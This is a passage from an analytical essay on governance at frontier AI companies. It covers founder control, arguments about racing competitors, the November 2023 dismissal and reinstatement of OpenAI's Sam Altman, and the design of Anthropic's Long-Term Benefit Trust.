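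Other sceptics think that internal roles can work only if someone outside the company can enforce them. Toner and her fellow former director Tasha McCauley argued this in *The Economist* in May 2024. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure might become a model for responsible AI development. They concluded from their time there that nobody should rely on self-governance under such strong profit incentives, and they wanted governments to regulate. Their case is that if self-governance failed at OpenAI, which had a nonprofit in charge and a board with a duty to humanity, it is unlikely to do better at an ordinary company.

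Toner and McCauley knew the board's work firsthand, but they had also lost the dispute they described. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, published a reply in the same magazine. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode is therefore better evidence that a board may fail to remove a chief executive than that it would fail to stop a dangerous release.

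Tallarita also concludes that AI needs government controls, which he compares to those on nuclear proliferation. In the meantime, he wants companies to keep experimenting, for example by choosing directors with more varied views and more time for the job. A rule that applies to every company would address his point about staff leaving, because a researcher who moved to a competitor would face the same rule there. An agreement with one company lacks this advantage and may not last. Fortune reported a warning that OpenAI may ask for changes to its October 2025 agreement.

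The outside enforcer's motives also matter. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not those who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

### Shares and contracts are documents too

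A good reply to this view is that most of the power in these disputes is itself written down. A founder outvotes other shareholders because a charter gives some shares more votes. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from investment and computing agreements, and employees had a stake in Altman's return because the company had granted them shares. The investors' last resort at Anthropic is also a written power, which Fried and Reiter describe as a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of investors dismiss the guardians of the mission.

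Written agreements can also separate control from financial stakes. The OpenAI Foundation has a 26% stake, but its agreements still let it choose all the directors, so its share of the profits is a poor guide to its formal power. An analysis published by The Fletcher School in February 2026 instead equates the 26% stake with giving up nearly three-quarters of the Foundation's control.

If this is right, the sceptics have described a conflict between documents that are not equally enforceable. An unpaid supplier can sue, and so can a shareholder whose votes the company refuses to count, but a safety adviser whom the chief executive ignores under a voluntary framework usually cannot. People who draft these arrangements could narrow the gap by putting safety conditions into the charter, share grants and computing contracts, which somebody already has the right and motive to enforce.

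The reply works better against investors and founders than against staff. A charter can remove a founder's extra votes, and a contract can forbid a supplier from cutting off computing power during a dispute. But a contract cannot make researchers do good work for a board they distrust, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

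## The view that founders should keep the final say

Schuett and the sceptics disagree about whether written roles can restrain a chief executive, but both want them to. Defenders of founder control think tight restraint is a mistake. They argue that founders see value that others miss, that a company that restricts itself helps less careful rivals, and that executives know more than the people who oversee them.

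### Control as protection for an idea

Legal scholars have mostly explained founder control by what founders can take from it, such as excessive pay, jobs for relatives or contracts with other companies they own. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Goshen and Hamdani argue that many founders instead want control because they expect other people to lose faith too early. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a plan that the founder sincerely believes will beat the market, but whose value outsiders cannot observe or verify. Such a founder is happy to split the profits in proportion to shareholdings, and wants control only to make sure the company carries out the plan.

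Trouble tends to come midway through a project. If a product is a year late, investors can't tell whether the founder is lazy, mistaken or unlucky, and if they hold the votes they may close the business. More information doesn't always help, because people can disagree about what the same figures mean. For example, before Anthropic's shares began trading, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was already profitable. But the Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expected the company to spend its first public years asking for patience while it burned billions.

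Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors shut down his first car company after he insisted on perfecting the design before selling anything. At his second, they replaced him after a similar dispute. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also succeeded under another man, with a car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story explains why founders value control but doesn't show that founders are always right.

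Goshen and Hamdani also accept that a founder whom nobody can remove may waste investors' money or take it. They therefore prefer founders whose voting majority comes from owning most of the shares, since those founders lose the most if the plan fails. Supervoting shares give the founder the same freedom without that discipline. Goshen and Hamdani want courts to look closely at controlling shareholders who try to separate their votes from their stake.

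Anthropic's founders don't meet this condition. The special share that gives them their majority carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. A defender could answer that a small stake is an advantage when the public bears the risk, because the founder gains less from a reckless launch. This argument has some merit, but 2% of a company with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion. Even if Amodei keeps the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, $6 billion would remain.

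The prospectus also calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, noted. This goes further than Goshen and Hamdani's argument, which concerns a founder who is trying to make money and will eventually succeed or fail at it. Stewardship of a mission has no comparable test, since a company can earn a great deal while making the world less safe. The claim also comes from a company that the founders run.

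Goshen and Hamdani would leave ordinary business decisions to the founder but let courts or the other shareholders check deals in which the founder has a conflict of interest. In their example, a founder who owns 60% of one company wants it to buy a component from another company that she owns outright. She may believe the component is essential, but the other shareholders have good reason to ask about the price.

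Releasing a dangerous model is partly similar, because the founder gains from it while other people bear much of the possible harm. Goshen and Hamdani's rules would not protect those people, who are mostly not shareholders. But if the reasoning behind those rules extends to outsiders at all, it supports an independent check on dangerous releases while leaving the founder free to choose products, staff and research.

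### How long founder control should last

Founder control has become common in technology. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) credits Google's 2004 share offering with showing that founders could keep control while holding much less than half of the economic stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. According to Ritter's figures, technology companies with more than one class have, since 1980, beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

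This is respectable evidence that founder control need not hurt investors. It is weaker evidence that control caused the gains, since investors are more likely to accept founder control when the founder has an attractive business or a good record. Three years is also a short period, and share prices don't reflect most of the harm a company does to other people.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that a founder's special skill matters most in the early years and tends to fade as the business changes, while the costs of being unable to replace the founder tend to rise. A founder with few shares also has little reason to step aside. Suppose she owns 4% of a company that would be worth $1 billion more under someone else. She would gain $40 million by leaving, so if she values her position at $100 million, she will stay.

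Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that founder control expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend it. Defenders of founder control can object that this only postpones the problem, because doubtful investors can use the vote to end a plan they don't understand. The objection is stronger at a company with a safety mission, where investors might remove a founder for being too careful. Investors aren't reliably cautious, either. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that founders may expose a company to excessive risk in pursuit of a fanciful vision, but adds that hedge funds' fee structures give them strong incentives to take high risks too.

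A company could answer the objection by giving the renewal vote to people with no financial stake. The timing is harder to fix. A company that went public in late 2026 would hold its first vote in 2036 at the earliest, and it may make its most dangerous decisions long before then. Expiry dates are a sensible protection against a founder's slow decline, but they do very little to constrain decisions about imminent releases.

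An admired founder may also have less need for the extra votes. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that star chief executives hold power over boards because people think they are uniquely valuable, whatever their formal rights. The extra votes therefore matter most once people lose faith in the founder. Goshen and Hamdani think that is when the founder most needs protection, but Bebchuk and Kastiel worry that the doubters may be right.

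### The argument from the race

The case that restraint helps rivals is specific to companies in a race, and it does not depend on the founder having unusual talent. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Other companies will keep developing powerful AI if this one holds back.
2. The company in the lead has a large influence on how safely the technology develops.
3. This company is more careful than the rivals who would overtake it.
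4. A binding safety rule would cost this company its lead.

Therefore a binding rule would make the world less safe, and the company's leaders should be free to set it aside.

In 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause on its own, and its prospectus contains some of this reasoning. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would accept outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

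An invented example shows when the argument holds. Alder is a careful company, and Birch is less careful. Each can release a model now or wait three months to repair its safeguards. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars, followed by the chance of a severe accident.

| | Birch waits | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Alder waits | Alder 6, Birch 6; risk 2% | Alder 2, Birch 9; risk 14% |
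| Alder releases now | Alder 9, Birch 2; risk 6% | Alder 4, Birch 4; risk 10% |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Yet both would earn more, and the public would be safer, if both waited than if both released. If Birch is certain to release, the defenders are right on these numbers, because Alder's restraint would raise the risk from 10% to 14% by leaving Birch, the careless company, alone in the lead.

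The answer changes if Birch might follow Alder's example. Let *q* be the chance that Birch waits when Alder does, and suppose that Birch certainly releases if Alder releases. Waiting then lowers the risk when

2*q* + 14(1 − *q*) < 10,

which means when *q* is greater than one third. Profit gives Birch no reason to follow, so the chance depends on whether customers, staff, insurers or a government would punish it for going ahead.

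The answer also depends on how much harm Birch would do with its lead. If the risk when only Birch releases were 8% instead of 14%, Alder would make the world safer by waiting, whatever Birch did. The higher figure is plausible if an early release lets a company gain a permanent lead. The lower one is more plausible if most of the danger comes from criminals misusing whatever models are available, since each additional model gives them another chance. Nobody can measure this risk well, and Alder's chief executive, who earns more by releasing in every case, has a motive to guess high.

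The fourth premise also depends on the length of the delay. A company six months ahead can wait three weeks and still be ahead, so the premise fails for many of the delays a safety committee might demand.

A further weakness of the argument is that every company in the race can use it. Birch's chief executive may sincerely believe that Alder is the reckless one. If both companies act on the argument, both release, and the risk is 10% when it could have been 2%. At most one of them can be the more careful company, so outsiders learn nothing about which it is when a company makes the argument.

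Defenders can fairly reply that an argument may be true for one company even if others misuse it, since some company is the most careful. A company that makes this argument needs evidence that a sceptical outsider could check, such as independent test results or a history of expensive delays. It could also promise to wait if its rivals do. This is better than racing because it gives the companies a way to reach the safest outcome, although the company making the promise gives up nothing until a rival accepts it.

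Even when all four premises hold, it doesn't follow that the chief executive should decide alone. Alder could adopt a rule to wait unless a rival has released a comparable model, and let a board committee judge whether one has. Executives may hear of a rival's progress first, but some of what they hear will be rumour, which seems a reason to have somebody else examine the evidence before the company acts on it.

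### What executives know and overseers do not

Written rules also become outdated. Goshen and Hamdani point out that founders and investors cannot settle all future disputes by contract, because they can't foresee every situation and may be unable to prove later that one has arisen. Safety rules have both problems. A company might have promised in 2024 to pause when a model passed a certain hacking test. Two years later, cheap, widely available models might pass it, while the serious danger came from something the test did not measure. A chief executive who followed the rule to the letter would stop harmless work and might let a dangerous model through.

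Overseers often have other jobs. KSL reported in October 2026 that the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such overseers will know less about a new model than the researchers who built it.

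How much the overseers' lack of knowledge matters depends on the question they have to answer. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes expertise, but recognising a broken rule takes very little. Narasimhan's industry cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so he has presumably seen capable, confident scientists have to wait. The gap in knowledge is also partly the company's choice, since it can give its overseers staff, access and time.

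Founders' superior knowledge isn't evidence that their motives are more trustworthy, either. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Giving the founders the final say is also a gamble on character, and they have far more money at stake than the trustees do.

Defenders have a better point about the overseers' incentives. People will blame a committee that approves a disastrous release, but few will blame it for blocking a model that would have sped up medical research, so it may be too cautious. Some excess caution is justified for accidents that could kill many people, but probably not for an ordinary product. Overseers should therefore have strong powers over a short list of severe risks and little say over anything else.

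### Revising a rule and ignoring it

If rules fit badly, leaders need a way to change them, not permission to disregard them. Suppose a company's rules require three weeks of outside testing before each release, and the testers develop a method that takes four days. In March the chief executive proposes a shorter period, the board agrees, and the company publishes the new rule with its reasons. It releases a model in June after four days of tests. Now suppose instead that the company says nothing in March and releases the same model in June after the same four days of tests, while its published rule still promises three weeks.

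The model is equally safe in both versions. But in the first, staff and outsiders had three months to object, and they know what the company will do next time. In the second, they may never discover that the rule no longer applies, and the company may have no good reason for its next shortcut. The arguments about ageing rules and part-time overseers support only the first version.

A company can blur the difference by revising a rule just before the release it would have blocked. Publishing the change doesn't solve this if it comes too late. OpenAI's companion framework gives the company 30 days to publish, which could end after a model is already on sale. It would help if changes took effect only after a waiting period, such as 60 days, or applied only to models the company has not yet begun to train.

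Defenders of discretion will say that 60 days is a long time when companies are competing to move first, and that publishing reasons may reveal plans to competitors. Both concerns are real. A company could address them with an emergency exception that requires the consent of a named person outside management. That person would see the full reasons, while the public would get a shorter account. The chief executive could still move quickly, but would have to persuade someone whose job and pay did not depend on whether they agreed.

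## OpenAI in November 2023 and whether a board can remove a chief executive

A board can dismiss a chief executive quickly, but the dismissal may not last. Those who trust written roles, such as Schuett, would expect it to last if the directors are independent and can show others solid evidence. Sceptics would expect staff, investors and suppliers to decide whether it lasts, however good the evidence. Defenders of founder control would expect part-time directors to misjudge and damage a company that its founder understands better.

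OpenAI's board tested these expectations when it dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him the following Tuesday. Much of what is known about those days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Altman testified at the 2026 trial that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. He therefore had no supervoting shares, and nothing in writing protected him from dismissal by the directors.

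### The directors' powers on paper

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise capital and capped investors' returns, initially at 100 times their investment. OpenAI specified that the nonprofit would keep control. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the for-profit arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In the arm's operating agreement, OpenAI later warned investors that the arm might never make a profit and that they would be wise to invest "in the spirit of a donation".

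The directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also commits in its charter to considering the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", a line that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* cites in defending nonprofit control. A director could therefore argue that the mission did not require OpenAI to survive.

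The nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls "full management control" of the for-profit arm, so its directors could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, without asking investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board but did have some formal power. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listing "Major Decisions" that needed investors' approval. These included changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Under those terms, Microsoft had contributed enough of the money to block them.

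### Five days in November

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said this was not feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Six directors remained: Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a security research centre at Georgetown University. They had only half the votes, so they needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

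At the independent directors' request, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field). They told Murati that night. The next day, Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of the decision.

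The directors told Altman of their decision at noon on Friday, and the company published its announcement immediately. OpenAI (2023) stated that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors had lost confidence in him. The announcement gave no examples, and Altman testified that the directors would not explain further in private. He told them that a blog post announcing the decision would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop it.

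Brockman had lost his board seat but was supposed to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and so did OpenAI's head of research and a few other researchers.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening Microsoft had prepared paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI.

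That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic's leaders were interested but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Toner later called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto reported in the same live coverage of the trial.

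Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday. As interim chief executive, Murati had rehired him, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a statement, the directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Hours later, Nadella announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run a research group at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023).

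Within days, more than 750 OpenAI employees had signed a letter telling the directors that they might also leave for the Microsoft subsidiary. Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The employees had money at stake. The share sale of early 2024 was pending, and they would have made far less from it if the company had fallen apart. Microsoft's plan to match their shares would have reduced their financial loss from leaving. But in the letter they objected to how the directors had dismissed Altman and to the second change of chief executive, and nobody has established how much the money influenced them.

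By Tuesday the negotiations had turned to who would sit on a new board, and Altman texted Nadella and other Microsoft executives to ask about candidates. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored him. The board did have the formal right to ignore him, but doing so would have been risky because the directors were trying to stop employees from leaving en masse for Microsoft.

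That night the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. D'Angelo would stay on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. The new directors would commission an investigation into Altman's conduct.

| | OpenAI's directors |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| 17 to 21 November 2023 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
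| Under the agreement | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

### The review and the witnesses

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about how safe or secure the products were, how fast development was going, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers.

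WilmerHale found fault with both sides. It found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen that removing him would destabilise the company. They had, however, described their reasons accurately in their announcement and acted within their discretion. WilmerHale added that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But a board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts them.

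The review had an awkward origin because Altman had proposed the three-person board and agreed that Taylor would handle the investigation. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in their live coverage that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close personal ties to Musk, testified that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether she is right.

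*OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes Toner and McCauley's joint statement responding to the review. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and said no single event had caused the dismissal.

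The witnesses did give examples. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied that the directors had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed them about the launch. The directors also thought he had not been candid about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. He testified that he had held a position in the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it.

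Another example concerned the board's membership. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic and criticising OpenAI. Altman told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, but that director denied saying so.

Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson and regretted "the misunderstandings" with the board. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

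### A real power without enough support

One explanation is that the directors had the formal power they needed but too few supporters. No court or shareholder overturned the dismissal. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors still outnumbered him and could have kept Shear in the job. They gave in because Shear might soon have had almost no staff, even with their full backing.

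This is roughly what the argument about superstakeholders predicts, and Altman acknowledged Microsoft's part in it. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) quotes Altman as saying that he would return "with the new board and w satya's support".

Microsoft's offer also made it harder to argue that losing the company would serve the mission, because the same people would have resumed the work at Microsoft under Altman, without a nonprofit board that could dismiss him. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case.

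The directors did, however, start with some support. Sutskever had first approached Toner about Altman, and Murati had supplied much of the evidence. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If both had publicly defended the decision that Friday, some staff might have accepted it.

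Murati did not defend the dismissal. Toner said that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the directors could "legitimize" it, and that she never told her own team that her complaints had contributed to it. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the directors had not followed a process that could be trusted, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner's complaint has some merit, but the directors had given Murati less than a day to prepare for one of the hardest jobs in the industry.

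Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter is easier than changing jobs, especially when hundreds of colleagues have signed it. Nadella did not want to hire them all, and testified that the plan was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he feared that they would otherwise go to a competitor. If the board had waited another week, it might have lost fewer staff than it feared, or it might have lost the company. The three directors had no other source of researchers and little means of finding out which would happen.

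### Poor preparation and silence

Sutskever blamed the directors' inexperience for what he called a rushed process. The evidence for poor preparation is strong, and some of it comes from his own deposition. He had relied on Murati for many of the accusations in the memo and had not checked them with the other people involved. For example, he repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, a start-up investor he had run, without speaking to the colleague who had told her. Sutskever named people for the directors to interview but did not recall any discussion of interviewing them. Asked why he had not spoken to several people himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He also said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

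Toner acknowledged that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or consulted any investor or customer. The directors also misjudged the employees, whom Sutskever had expected not to feel strongly either way.

Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and led its research, but he predicted the staff's reaction no better than Toner and McCauley, who did not attend every board meeting in person and had little contact with him. This counts against the argument, which defenders of founder control might make, that the episode proves part-time overseers know too little to decide who should run a company.

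The four directors also had a reason to act quickly and secretly. They had exactly enough votes to dismiss Altman, and he had already discussed Toner's possible departure from the board with Sutskever. If he had learned of the plan, he could have tried to change the mind of any of the four before they voted. Interviewing a dozen employees would probably have alerted him. Independent auditors of the kind Schuett proposes might have solved part of this problem, since they could have asked executives about their dealings with Altman during routine work, well before anyone planned to dismiss him.

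Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for what the directors did after noon on Friday, because Altman knew by then and they had only their reasons left to hide from him. Nadella could not get a clear explanation from them, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. By Monday he was calling for changes to OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The directors may have stayed silent because they had acted in haste and hesitated to publish accusations they had not checked.

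A full explanation might still not have persuaded people. Murati knew the reasons better than almost anyone, and the directors went through them with her again on Sunday night, but she kept working for Altman's return. The new board had three months, a law firm and the cooperation of many witnesses, and it unanimously kept him. That is some evidence that the accusations would not have persuaded people in November, although Altman had helped to choose the new board, so it probably judged him less harshly than others would have.

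Better preparation would probably have helped, because the directors made many avoidable mistakes. They could have hired a lawyer to check the memo, found a successor willing to defend the decision, and given Nadella a reason he could repeat to customers. These steps would have improved the board's odds of winning over undecided staff, but would have done less to counter Microsoft's $25 billion plan or to persuade people who simply wanted to work for Altman.

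### Whether safety was the issue

If the dispute had nothing to do with safety, it may reveal little about whether an AI company's safety roles constrain its leaders. WilmerHale's finding suggests that the dispute was not about safety. Murati also said her concerns were "completely management related", and the directors did not cite safety when they announced the dismissal. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggested directors had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem.

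WilmerHale ruled out concerns about product safety as the origin of the decision, but it did not find that the directors' trust in Altman was irrelevant to safety. In their statement that Sunday, the directors complained that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to "effectively supervise the company in the manner it was mandated to do". A board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it will have trouble supervising the company, including the safety of its new models.

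Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety procedures. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about the internal panel that reviewed new models. Sutskever later admitted that he knew of this only secondhand. Murati texted Altman on the Sunday night that the directors did not want his "hand on agi", which suggests that they were worried about more than office politics.

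The directors probably dismissed Altman over doubts about his honesty, which mattered to them partly because they were supposed to oversee dangerous technology. The episode tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, which backs a safety committee's veto, but not the veto itself, because the directors had not discovered an unsafe model and tried to stop its release.

A clear safety reason might have changed the outcome. A failed safety test is easier to explain to staff than a pattern of small deceptions, and some researchers might have sided with the directors if there had been one. But employees who trusted Altman might also have trusted his view of the test, and the testimony doesn't show how they would have reacted.

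### What it cost Altman

Altman lost his job for four days and his board seat for nearly four months. Until he rejoined the board, he answered to three directors, including one who had helped dismiss him, and they could discuss him without him present.

Altman does not seem to have regarded the investigation as a formality. When Summers' name came up, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who considered Summers too mercurial, warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry". Altman replied that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company. Although almost the whole negotiation went his way, he could not get a board that was certain to keep him.

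The new directors tightened the conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees' complaints and created more board committees. They returned Altman to the board in March 2024 as one of seven directors. Brockman was still not a director in May 2026.

The damage to Altman's reputation lasted longer. Sutskever's memo and Murati's messages became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, and Musk's lawyer spent more than ten minutes of the cross-examination on people who had called Altman a liar.

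These losses were real, and they give a chief executive some reason to keep directors better informed. But they were small compared with what Altman kept, and three of the four directors who signed his dismissal lost their seats permanently. The losses also may not have changed how he ran the company. Murati, who stayed on under him, testified that after his return he continued to decide slowly, avoid controversial questions and tell people what they wanted to hear.

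## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and whether leaders can outvote their overseers

Before Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, he helped choose the directors who would judge him. A power over a chief executive is a weak constraint if the chief executive can replace the people who hold it or rewrite the document that grants it. Anthropic's founders tried to make both difficult by giving a trust the right to choose most of the company's directors. How far they succeeded depends on voting rules that changed substantially when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

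### The 2023 design

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the trust began with ordinary company law, under which only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Members of the public who might be harmed by a company's products cannot bargain with it as customers and suppliers can, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public on an unusual scale. Its status as a public benefit corporation allowed directors to consider these people but gave them no personal reason to do so. Directors have such a reason when they owe their seats to trustees with a public purpose.

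*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the mechanism, which the three helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. The trust received Class T shares, a special class used mainly to elect and remove some of the directors. It was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untried structure.

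The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law can serve an aim rather than particular people. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. It has five voting trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, and Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who became chair.

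The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to its value to the trust. It must also warn the trustees before it takes certain major steps, one of which, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), is handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and to make sure that leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing them to market. It did not expect them to get involved in everyday business.

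The lawyers also provided three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third route a "failsafe" and said that the required supermajority would grow along with the trust's power. It described the whole arrangement as an experiment and wanted a way out if it went wrong.

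### The missing percentages

The failsafe led early critics to ask whether the trust had any real power. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or said how large the supermajority had to be. If two thirds of the votes were enough, and a few investors and founders held that many, the trustees would keep their powers only as long as those people allowed it.

Some of the numbers came out by way of the state of Delaware, where Anthropic has to file its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of share. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained copies from the state and shared them online, as Willison (2026) recounts. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes a clause that could be satisfied in two ways:

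- A specified portion of the founders' voting stock agrees, along with at least half of the Series A preferred stock, which went to early investors, and at least 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock.
- Holders of at least 85% of all general votes agree.

The 85% excluded the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock. Both thresholds were demanding, since investors could not use the first route without the founders, and anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block the second. But if the founders and nearly all the investors agreed, the trustees could not have stopped them by voting.

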